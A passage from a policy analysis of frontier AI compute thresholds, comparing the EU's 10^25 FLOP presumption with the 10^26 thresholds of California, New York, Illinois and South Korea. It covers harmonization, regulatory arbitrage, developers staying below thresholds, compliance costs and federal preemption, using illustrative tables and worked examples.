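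A shared threshold could be slow to correct if it turned out to be wrong. Romano calls the process for revising Basel cumbersome because so many countries have to take part. The second accord appeared in 2004, 16 years after the first, although regulators made smaller amendments in between. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months over a 16-year period, it would double 12 times, and an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^22. A threshold left at 10^26 would miss models that reached that ability with less compute. The EU can currently change its threshold without waiting for the United States, California or South Korea. A shared number would take away that freedom unless the agreement included a quick way to revise it.

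Governments could borrow Romano's review process to preserve some of this freedom. Each could lower its threshold at any time, since a lower threshold can't cause anyone to miss more models at the first filter. A government that wanted to raise its threshold would have to show the others that the change wouldn't increase the risk to them. Regulators would still need enough staff to examine the extra models that a lower threshold brings in.

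### Using different tests instead

Before California passed SB 53, the state's expert report of June 2025 argued that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary. The experts preferred to consider what a model can do, how much access people have to it, where they use it and how it behaves when testers try to make it misbehave. A small model that helps design malware could then receive scrutiny, while a large one that only analyses business data might not. Lawmakers nevertheless excluded models below the compute threshold, as the California State Assembly recorded.

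Each kind of test has its own blind spot.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can still miss | When officials can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large models | Efficient smaller models | Before training |
| Capability | Dangerous abilities in a model of any size | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Once there is a version to test |
| Company revenue or research spending | All models from a rich developer | Dangerous models from small developers | Before training |
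| Number of users | Widely used models of any size | A little-used model that helps someone build a weapon | After release |
| Reported incidents | Dangers that nobody predicted | Dangers that haven't yet caused an incident | After something goes wrong |

A test based on the company could address the gap McCandlish described without changing the compute threshold. If California applied the incident-reporting duty to every model from a frontier developer, the duty would cover the smaller Claude models too. It would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model with little compute, for example by training it on a larger model's answers.

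A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, takes the company approach much further. It lists six measures of size:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
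- training compute above 10^26 FLOP, which a commission could adjust;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The initiative also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. The six measures catch mostly the same companies, since a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP has usually raised a lot of money and hired many people. They therefore add much less protection than six unrelated measures would.

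It also matters whether a law covers a model that meets any of its tests or only a model that meets all of them. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of dangerous models and each cover 20% of harmless ones, for unrelated reasons.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 30% | 20% |
| Covered if either test is met | 9% | 36% |
| Covered only if both tests are met | 51% | 4% |

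The EU uses the "either" rule, since the Commission can also designate models below its compute threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Designation lets the EU reach dangerous models below 10^25 FLOP, but officials have to notice each one first.

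California uses the "both" rule for its heavier duties, and South Korea's law and Anthropic's framework also combine compute with other conditions. These extra conditions spare companies that officials think pose little risk or can't afford to comply. They can't make up for a compute threshold that is too high, because a model has to exceed that threshold before the other conditions matter.

The November review would give California some tests that don't depend on training compute. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. Developers could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI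 development. This would reveal a risk that training thresholds miss, because a company could run thousands of AI researchers on models that each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

These proposals need the legislature's approval. UA.News describes the baseline standards as rules for major developers of advanced models, which is narrower than the governor's promise to cover all AI companies. If UA.News is right, lawmakers will still have to define "major" and "advanced", and they may choose the 10^26 threshold again.

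Governments could also differ in whom they regulate. CSIS notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed obligations on companies that provide computing power as well as on developers. A cloud company that reported large training jobs could expose a developer that had miscounted or hidden its compute, but its reports wouldn't catch a dangerous model that really was below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many governments will want incident reports whenever a model causes serious harm within their borders. A government could require these whatever the model's size, although they would come too late for the people already harmed.

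Romano's warning about harmonization applies to AI best in the case of capability tests. Scientists are still working out how to test for dangerous abilities, and if every government used the same test, a dangerous model that wrongly passed it would pass everywhere. Two evaluation teams using different methods have a real chance of catching each other's errors. Governments could agree to start testing at 10^25 operations and still let their evaluators use different methods.

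They could also check whether a second method was worth paying for. Suppose one team examined 50 models and missed 5 dangerous ones that later caused trouble. If another team's method would have caught 4 of those 5, the two methods mostly miss different models. They share the same weaknesses if the second method would have caught none.

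## Can developers escape by choosing a country with a higher threshold?

A low threshold in the EU protects people elsewhere only if developers can't easily avoid it. Training a model or incorporating in another country doesn't exempt a developer that still sells in the EU. A developer can avoid the EU's duties by keeping its model off the European market or by training a smaller one, but it would then lose its European customers or usually end up with a weaker product.

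### What brings a developer under each law

Whether a developer can escape a law by moving depends on what brings it under that law. If the law applied to training inside a country, a developer could avoid it by renting chips abroad. It could avoid a law that applied to companies incorporated in the country by incorporating elsewhere. American company law works roughly this way, so a business with all its offices in California can incorporate in Delaware and follow Delaware's rules on directors and shareholders.

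Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the law applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before the model goes on the market. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore subject to the systemic-risk duties if its developer sells it in the EU, even if the chips are in Texas. The duties don't apply if the developer sells it only in the United States, even if the chips are in Ireland.

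The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines count both paid and free releases, whether customers download the model or use it through a cloud service or chatbot. They also count a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

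A model can also enter the EU through another company's product. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into software and sells the software in Germany. The American developer is generally the model's provider under EU law. If the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Canadian company would become the provider and take on the legal duties, though it might know far less about how the model was trained.

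The reach of California's law, SB 53, is less clear. AGORA's copy defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to, with no condition on where the training happens. Courts generally presume that a California statute doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state, so a developer with no staff, chips or customers there would have a good argument that SB 53 doesn't apply to it. That argument would be much weaker for a developer that sells there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

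New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Senate's text. A company that sold its model only in Asia could therefore avoid the law by training outside New York, but a company with customers in New York could not. MultiState notes that California's law has no such clause, and that the clause could help New York defend its law against a claim that it interferes with interstate trade.

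South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies outside the country, as Cooley explains. It covers AI activities that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. To make the law easier to enforce, Korea requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration lists three tests, any of which can trigger this requirement: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in Korea.

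| Law | Territorial hook | If the developer trains or incorporates elsewhere but still sells there | If the developer never sells the model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market | Applies | Doesn't apply, unless the model enters through another company's product |
| California SB 53 | No separate clause | Very probably applies | Unclear, but probably applies to developers based in California |
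| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York | Applies | Applies only if the developer trains or runs the model in New York |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Effect on the Korean market or users | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |

Only the EU row applies to a middle-band model, because the other three laws have thresholds of 10^26. Its developer can escape the EU's duties by giving up the EU market, but not by moving to California.

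### A game between companies and governments

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) analyse this kind of choice as a game in *AI regulation*. Differences between countries let companies take advantage of the most lenient rules (arbitrage), but can also force them to build separate products for separate markets (fragmentation) and lose the savings from selling one product everywhere. Governments face a similar trade-off, since a country that insists on its own rules may lose companies or products to other countries.

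In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the game within one country. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or tightens enforcement, for example by extending the law to foreign conduct that affects its citizens. Companies can then leave the market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

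The EU's law has covered foreign providers from the beginning, so a developer can't evade the threshold just by being based abroad. If the Commission enforces the law well, a developer with a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP mostly has to choose between complying and leaving the EU market.

When many countries play this game at once, the model has four possible outcomes. The last column applies them to compute thresholds, which Lancieri and colleagues don't discuss.

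| Outcome | What happens | With compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage, while companies still sell across borders | The EU stays at 10^25 and the others at 10^26 |
| International harmonization | Governments agree on common or compatible rules because the differences have become too expensive | All use one threshold |
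| Unilateral imposition, or the "Brussels Effect" | Companies follow one powerful market's strict rules everywhere | Developers evaluate every model above 10^25, wherever they sell it |
| Global fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon some markets | Developers make special models for the EU or stop selling there |

The present thresholds fit the first row best. Lancieri and colleagues expect an outcome between the first and last rows, in which governments insist on their own rules where they care most and cooperate where doing so has clear economic benefits. They think a Brussels Effect is unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because Meta and Apple have withheld AI products from Europe.

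Safety evaluation may be an exception, because a company that has tested a model for Europe has the results for every market. The game has no numbers, so it can't show how likely any of the four outcomes is. Lancieri and colleagues support their forecast with examples from cloud computing and from privacy, competition and intellectual property law, but the incentives in those fields may differ from those in AI.

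### Would governments weaken their rules to attract developers?

The usual fear is a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to win business from each other. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay from United Nations University, compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. It warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a country with fewer restrictions.

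Moving to another country can help a developer escape rules that apply where models are built. It doesn't help if the rules apply where models are sold, which is roughly how the EU's work. Suppose California raised its threshold to 10^27 to attract developers. A company that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have all of its EU duties when it sold in Europe. If it stayed in Paris, it would get the same relief on its Californian sales as a local company. The higher threshold would therefore make California very little more attractive as a place to build models.

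Governments may still compete in other ways. Lancieri and colleagues interpret President Trump's Executive Order 14179, which replaced Biden-era AI safety policy in January 2025, as a signal that could draw companies to the United States. Companies can also weaken a law just by threatening to leave. Lancieri and colleagues say that Mistral partly succeeded in shaping the EU's rules to suit its interests, and that the greatest danger is harmonization on terms written by the industry. If that happened with compute thresholds, the EU might raise its threshold to 10^26 even though hardly any developers had left.

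In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict standards can spread from one government to others. Federal law let California set stricter exhaust standards for new cars than the rest of the country. Carmakers met them to keep their Californian customers, other states adopted the standards too, and in 1990 Congress brought the national standards up to California's. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market then supported stricter standards in Europe. A company that has already paid to meet a strict rule loses little if other governments adopt it, and may gain an advantage over rivals that haven't.

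Anthropic's proposal for an American threshold of 10^25 fits this pattern, since the company sells in the EU and has to follow the EU's rules anyway. But Anthropic gives a different reason for the proposal, and a single example isn't enough to show a trend. Vogel's mechanism also requires a market too valuable to abandon. California was such a market for carmakers, and the EU is one for the largest AI developers, but a small country with a threshold of 10^24 might lose access to products.

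Research on pollution havens tests whether strict rules drive production abroad. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Levinson and Taylor estimated that, for the average industry, regulation changed net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the total growth in trade. So strict rules shifted some production abroad, but they explained only a small part of the growth in trade.

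That result probably overstates what compute thresholds would do. A steelmaker can move its mill to Mexico and ship the steel back, because American pollution rules apply to the mill. The EU's threshold works more like a rule that all steel sold in Europe must meet a certain standard, so moving the mill wouldn't avoid it.

The comparison would be closer if a government regulated the data centre where training happens. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that environmental costs affect trade more in industries that can move easily. A developer can rent chips in another country much faster than a steelmaker can build a mill there. A rule on training sites would therefore be easier to escape than the EU's current rule, unless the countries with most of the chips adopted it together.

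### When leaving is cheaper than complying

Suppose a developer has to pay F a year to keep its models on the EU market under the systemic-risk duties. It earns R a year there and keeps a share m of that revenue after the other costs of serving European customers. Leaving is worthwhile if

F > m × R

If m is 40%, a company with $2 billion of EU revenue makes $800 million a year there, so it won't leave to save $20 million. Even with a 2% margin, it would make $40 million and stay. A company with $5 million of EU revenue makes $2 million, so it may well leave to save $6 million. With a 40% margin, any company facing that $6 million cost would lose money in the EU if its revenue there were below $15 million, though it might stay if it expected its EU sales to grow quickly.

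The duties are therefore most likely to drive out companies with little European business. A revenue test like California's can keep some of them in the market by giving smaller companies lighter duties. The table assumes that the EU adopted a revenue test set at $500 million worldwide and that the lighter duties cost $500,000 a year.

| Company | Worldwide revenue | EU revenue | EU profit before compliance | Cost of full duties | Without a revenue test | With a revenue test |
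|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with many European customers | $10 billion | $2 billion | $800 million | $20 million | Stays | Stays, with full duties |
| Small | $20 million | $5 million | $2 million | $6 million | Leaves | Stays, with light duties |
| Large, with few European customers | $3 billion | $5 million | $2 million | $6 million | Leaves | Leaves |

The test doesn't help keep the last row's company in the European market, because it measures worldwide revenue, while the decision to leave depends on European revenue. New York's test also counts the gross revenues of a developer and its affiliates without limiting them to sales in the state. A test based on local revenue would keep more companies in the market, but it would also lighten the duties of rich developers that earn little locally and can afford to evaluate their models.

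Any revenue test has a price, since the small company in the table stays in Europe only because the EU asks less of it.

When a company withholds a middle-band model from Europe, none of the other laws covers it. If California, New York, Illinois and South Korea also used 10^25 and required similar evaluations, the company would save much less by withholding it, because it would need the same tests to sell almost anywhere else.

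### What has kept AI products out of Europe

Fritz and Giardini, who track digital regulation around the world, argue that divergent rules can lead AI companies to abandon whole markets. They argue that small companies suffer most because they have the least money for compliance. Their examples include Meta and Apple, which both held back AI products from the EU. But the best-known European delays had causes other than the compute threshold.

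| Product | What happened in the EU | Rules blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after its first release elsewhere | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and introduced a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | Meta's 2024 licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation; Axios reported that the problem was data protection, not the AI Act |
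| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Apple announced a delay in June 2024 and brought the features to European iPhones in spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

All of these delays began before August 2025, when the duties attached to 10^25 first applied. Companies could have been preparing for those duties, but Meta's choices point the other way. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B without excluding Europeans, although that model is in the middle band. Two months later it withheld the image models, the largest of which has about 90 billion parameters. With the same 15 trillion training tokens, the formula from the first section gives

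C = 6 × (9 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out the image training, which probably added little compute. So Meta offered Europeans a model above the EU's threshold and withheld one below it.

The delays also show that a company can hold back a product without leaving the market for good. Three of the four products eventually reached Europe, at least in part. A short delay costs a company much less than an exit because it can keep selling its older products. The delay can also give its lawyers time to work out what the rules require. A company with $2 billion of European revenue is therefore more likely to respond to a strict threshold by releasing products late than by withdrawing.

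Neither Fritz and Giardini, nor Lancieri and colleagues, nor United Nations University names a developer that moved its training, headquarters or sales because of a compute threshold. This is only weak evidence that none has, because companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a data centre, and one that quietly decided never to enter Europe would leave little trace. The Commission also couldn't fine developers until August 2026, so the pressure to leave may have just begun.

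### Staying below the threshold

A developer can also avoid a threshold without changing where it trains or sells, by building a model small enough to fall below it. French companies show how strongly a legal threshold can affect size. Many French labour rules, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, began to apply when a firm reached 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, examined firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number at 50.

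They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Some firms had apparently chosen not to grow, rather than move to another country. Others in the cluster may have under-reported their number of employees, which would make the true effect on firm size smaller.

The same thing could happen with AI models, mainly those that would otherwise be slightly over a threshold. A developer planning a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up about a sixth of its training compute to avoid the EU's presumption. One planning 5 × 10^25 would have to give up four-fifths, and would probably have a much less competitive model as a result. As with the French firms, some developers might count their compute differently before they reduce it.

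Developers have less reason to keep a model below the EU's threshold than below California's, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. EU guidelines also limit what companies can gain by dividing the work between them. According to Freshfields, the Commission assumes that a company becomes a provider if it modifies another company's model using more than a third of the original training compute. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, but the final version doesn't, MultiState reports.

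Clustering among AI models would be hard to detect. Garicano and his co-authors had records for a whole country's firms, whereas Kumar and Manning's forecast implies only about 15 new middle-band models a year. If those models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one or two a year would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 by chance. Five in one year would be suspicious, since the probability of five or more by chance is below 2%. But outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by more than the width of that range. Sam McCandlish has claimed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but he didn't say how far below they were or whether the law had influenced their size.

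The Commission is in a better position to find out. It can ask developers of most general-purpose models for technical documentation that they have to keep, which states the training compute. This requirement covers models below 10^25 FLOP, though some open-source models are exempt. If the Commission found many models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and few at 1.1 × 10^25, it would have good evidence that developers were limiting training compute to stay below the threshold. SB 53 has no similar requirement for models below 10^26, so California would have to ask developers to volunteer the figures.

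## How much do different thresholds add to the cost of compliance?

A developer that sells its models everywhere has to follow every law that covers them. The difference between a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^26 adds little to the cost of doing so. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, yet a large developer still has to file separately with each state. Moving a threshold mainly changes which developers bear the cost of compliance.

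### Three kinds of cost

The largest cost is probably safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, fixing what the tests reveal and protecting the model from theft. A developer does most of this once for each model and can show the results to any regulator. But it has to repeat the paperwork for each law, because each requires its own forms, incident reports and disclosures. It also has to work out which laws apply to it.

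Only this last cost comes directly from having different thresholds. A developer that knows its model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP can compare that total with two thresholds in seconds. Different counting rules take more effort, because a developer near a threshold needs separate records of any work, such as generating synthetic data, that only some laws count.

The duties are even harder to establish, and specialists disagree about them in ways that don't involve the 10^26 figure. CSIS puts the usual deadline for reporting an incident in Illinois at 15 days, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 72 hours, as the statute does. CSIS says New York removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists them among the duties in all three states. CSIS says SB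 53 applies from January 2027, while Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives January 2026.

A developer has to pay lawyers to read the statutes. If that took 100 hours per regime at $1,000 an hour, five regimes would cost $500,000. This is a lot for a startup but very little for a company that spends billions on AI.

### What a common threshold would change

Suppose safety work costs $10 million a year and paperwork costs $1 million per regime, or roughly the pay of three specialists. Also suppose that each developer in the table sells in all five regimes (the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea) and meets any other conditions for coverage. The table leaves out legal research because it costs comparatively little.

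| Thresholds | Middle-band developer | Developer above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU at 10^25, the others at 10^26 | $11 million | $15 million |
| All at 10^25 | $15 million | $15 million |
| All at 10^26 | $0 | $15 million |

The developer above 10^26 pays $15 million in every case, so a common threshold saves it nothing. The developer could save up to $4 million if the five governments agreed on one set of forms, whatever thresholds they used.

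The middle-band developer pays $4 million more under a common threshold of 10^25 than under different thresholds, and $11 million less under a common threshold of 10^26. Of that $11 million saving, $10 million is safety work that no law would still require, and $1 million is paperwork. A government that raises its threshold to save developers money is therefore mostly judging that the safety work isn't worth what it costs.

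The effect on the industry's total compliance cost also depends on which common threshold governments choose. With ten middle-band developers and five above 10^26, the total is now $185 million a year. A common threshold of 10^25 would raise it to $225 million, while one of 10^26 would lower it to $75 million.

These figures count all safety work as a cost of the law, although many developers would do some of it anyway. If both developers would spend $8 million of the $10 million voluntarily, the law costs the middle-band developer $3 million and the larger one $7 million, of which $5 million is paperwork. Complaints about duplication are therefore most justified when they come from companies that would do most of the safety work without the law.

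Fixed costs also weigh most heavily on models just above a threshold. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a final training run costs about $14 million at 10^25 FLOP and $140 million at 10^26. Compliance at $11 million would add nearly 80% to the cost of the cheapest run in the middle band, but only about 8% to the most expensive. (Developers also pay for staff and failed experiments, so the share of their whole budget is smaller.)

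### Estimates of the real cost

The best-known estimates of what the EU AI Act costs cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Researchers made these estimates in 2021, two years before negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold, so the estimates don't cover the systemic-risk duties.

The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on checks that the system met the rules. These figures came from listing the tasks the law would require and pricing the time each would take. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate because it was proposing the law.

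In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation gave the much more alarming estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. His centre belongs to a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Mueller relied on the Commission's supporting study, which found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI investment.

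Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who co-wrote that study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. An estimate for frontier models would face the same problem, because the added cost depends heavily on how much testing developers would do without the law.

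The American debate includes strong claims about compliance costs but few dollar estimates. In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye calls fragmented regulation "a tax on experimentation" but doesn't estimate what a frontier developer would pay. CSIS compares the duties without estimating their cost. The $10 million and $1 million in the example are therefore assumptions, not estimates for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's systemic-risk duties.

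The price of the yearly audits in Illinois should provide better evidence of compliance costs. The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers will also give a definite figure for at least one of those costs.

### Which duties overlap

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a framework by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. A developer can use much of the same work to meet all of them.

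A developer that uses one framework to meet several states' requirements should spend less on complying with the second and third state laws than with the first. According to Mondaq, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with the requirements of all three states on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard.

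The remaining differences are mostly in the details.

| Duty | EU | American states | What a developer covered by all of them can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; sooner if lives are in immediate danger | Meet the shortest deadline |
| Keeping records | 10 years | Usually the model's life plus five years | Keep them until the later date |
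| Assessing risks | Includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control | Assess the longer list |
| Outside checks | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Yearly audit in Illinois; disclosure of any outside checks in California and New York | Pay for both kinds of check |

None of these differences forces a developer to break one law to follow another. A developer can meet the requirements in the first three rows by following the strictest rule everywhere, but then it gains nothing from California's longer deadline.

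The last row is more expensive because the two checks have different purposes. An Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its own safety framework, while an evaluator under the EU's code tests what the model can do. A developer might hire one firm for both but would still pay for two pieces of work.

Incident reporting also takes more work than meeting different deadlines, because the laws define incidents differently. Suppose a developer discovers a serious cybersecurity breach on a Monday morning. If every law covered the breach, reports would be due in New York and Illinois on Thursday, in the EU on Saturday and in California on the Tuesday of the week after next. But the EU's definition of a serious incident includes such breaches even when nobody is hurt, while California's may not. The developer has to decide whether the breach counts under each law before it can send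 one description to every regulator.

These costs could grow even if no threshold changes. Governor Newsom's November proposals would require third-party oversight in California and cap the use of AI systems to improve themselves, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A large developer might then need an audit in California as well as the one in Illinois, even though both states set their threshold at 10^26.

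AEI's comparison of the three state laws gives a reason to accept some of this expense. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Detailed rules would also become outdated separately in each state, and developers would have to track every revision.

### Would a threshold of 10^25 burden startups?

The sharpest dispute about cost concerns Anthropic's proposal for an American threshold of 10^25. In October 2025, before the proposal, the investor David Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to gain an advantage, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit everyone.

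When Anthropic's draft bill leaked a year later, Sacks wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St. On 30 November 2026 he argued that small firms and independent developers would struggle with expenses that large laboratories could easily absorb, as EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic replies that its proposal covers only large developers and would probably affect Anthropic more than most.

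Sacks is right that a fixed cost hurts small companies more. But they would be exempt if the bill keeps the size test in Anthropic's June framework, which covers only companies with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The next table assumes that each company trains a middle-band model, sells only in the United States and would pay $11 million a year to comply. The startup spends far less than $1 billion on research.

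| Company | AI revenue per year | Compliance as a share of revenue | Covered without a size test | Covered with the framework's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | 55% | Yes | No |
| Medium-sized developer | $600 million | 1.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Large laboratory | $10 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

Without the size test, the bill could ruin the startup while barely affecting the large laboratory, as Sacks fears. The test would exempt the startup from paying, which would give it a small advantage over its larger rivals. Some young companies would still have to comply, because a well-funded one could spend $1 billion on research before earning anything, but the cost would then be only about 1% of its research budget.

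It's unclear from public accounts whether the draft includes the test. Baker Botts describes the test as part of the framework and writes that the bill "materializes" the framework's ideas, but doesn't expressly say that the bill includes the test. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic has said that the draft doesn't include everything the company wants. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, thinks the draft closely matches the framework. The test is central to the framework's scope, so the draft probably includes it, but judging Sacks's objection requires checking the bill's definitions first.

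Sacks's "eventually" would make sense even if the revenue test applies. Startups grow, and training at 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper each year, so more companies will meet both the compute and revenue thresholds over time. The framework adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold only for inflation, while a successful AI company's revenue can grow much faster. But a company that reaches $500 million in AI revenue is no longer one of the small firms he wants to protect.

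His description of the frontier is also open to question. According to EconoTimes, leading models are associated with about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. If Sam McCandlish of Anthropic is right that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, some of the most capable models used far less compute than that. McCandlish's claim also supports Anthropic's point about who would be affected, because moving the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would newly cover many Claude models but change little for a rival whose models are all above 10^26. The extra cost to Anthropic might still be small, because it has to do similar safety work for the EU.

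Congress could also protect startups by dropping the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. They argue that tests based on a model's characteristics, including its training compute, may quickly go out of date. A company could also tell more easily whether the law applied, since it could check its size once a year instead of counting the compute used to train each model. But a small company with a dangerous model would not be covered, as it would not be under Anthropic's test.

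### Does the patchwork justify federal preemption?

Some critics of state AI laws want Congress to override them (preemption). State legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls such a patchwork of state laws "confusing and costly" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that many state bills impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published their essay on its website.

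Laye explains that those costs arise because a company that sells nationwide has to build the strictest state's rules into every product or release different versions in different states. Either way, one state's choice affects customers in the others.

But few of these bills involve compute thresholds. Laye's main examples are Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and restrictions on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois. For the largest models, he recommends safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which is close to what California already requires. Overriding the three frontier laws would not help the banks and hospitals that he says are struggling with Colorado's law. The House draft of June 2026 would have overridden certain state laws on AI development for three years. According to an analysis on Mondaq, it would have left much of the patchwork in place.

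The effect on a frontier developer depends on what replaces the state laws. The table uses the earlier assumptions for a developer that sells only in the United States and has a model above 10^26 FLOP.

| Arrangement | Required safety work | Paperwork | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three state laws | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| An equivalent federal law replaces them | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |
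| A federal law adds to them | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Congress overrides them and requires nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Replacing the state laws with an equivalent federal one saves $2 million in duplicated paperwork. Overriding them without a replacement saves $11 million more, but $10 million of that is the cost of the safety work. Careful developers would probably continue that work voluntarily, but officials couldn't require the others to do it.

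A weak federal law would fall between those two cases, and critics consider Anthropic's draft bill weak. According to Business Today, the bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and reports of critical incidents. Those are the main duties in the three frontier laws. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) says the bill could also prevent states from passing stronger laws.

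*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects responses that several critics made within days. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the bill would protect people less against catastrophic risks than existing law does. He objected most to the combination of a provision that seemed to stop states from suspending a dangerous model and a very demanding test for federal officials who wanted to suspend one. Bores argued that parts of the draft were weaker than state law, including its reporting deadlines and the risks it covered. He has an interest in defending the RAISE Act, but his point about deadlines is plausible, because Anthropic's framework allows 15 days for an incident report while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

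Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", according to CNA, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought there might be a good reason to limit the government's emergency powers, since a president could abuse them against an AI company he disliked.

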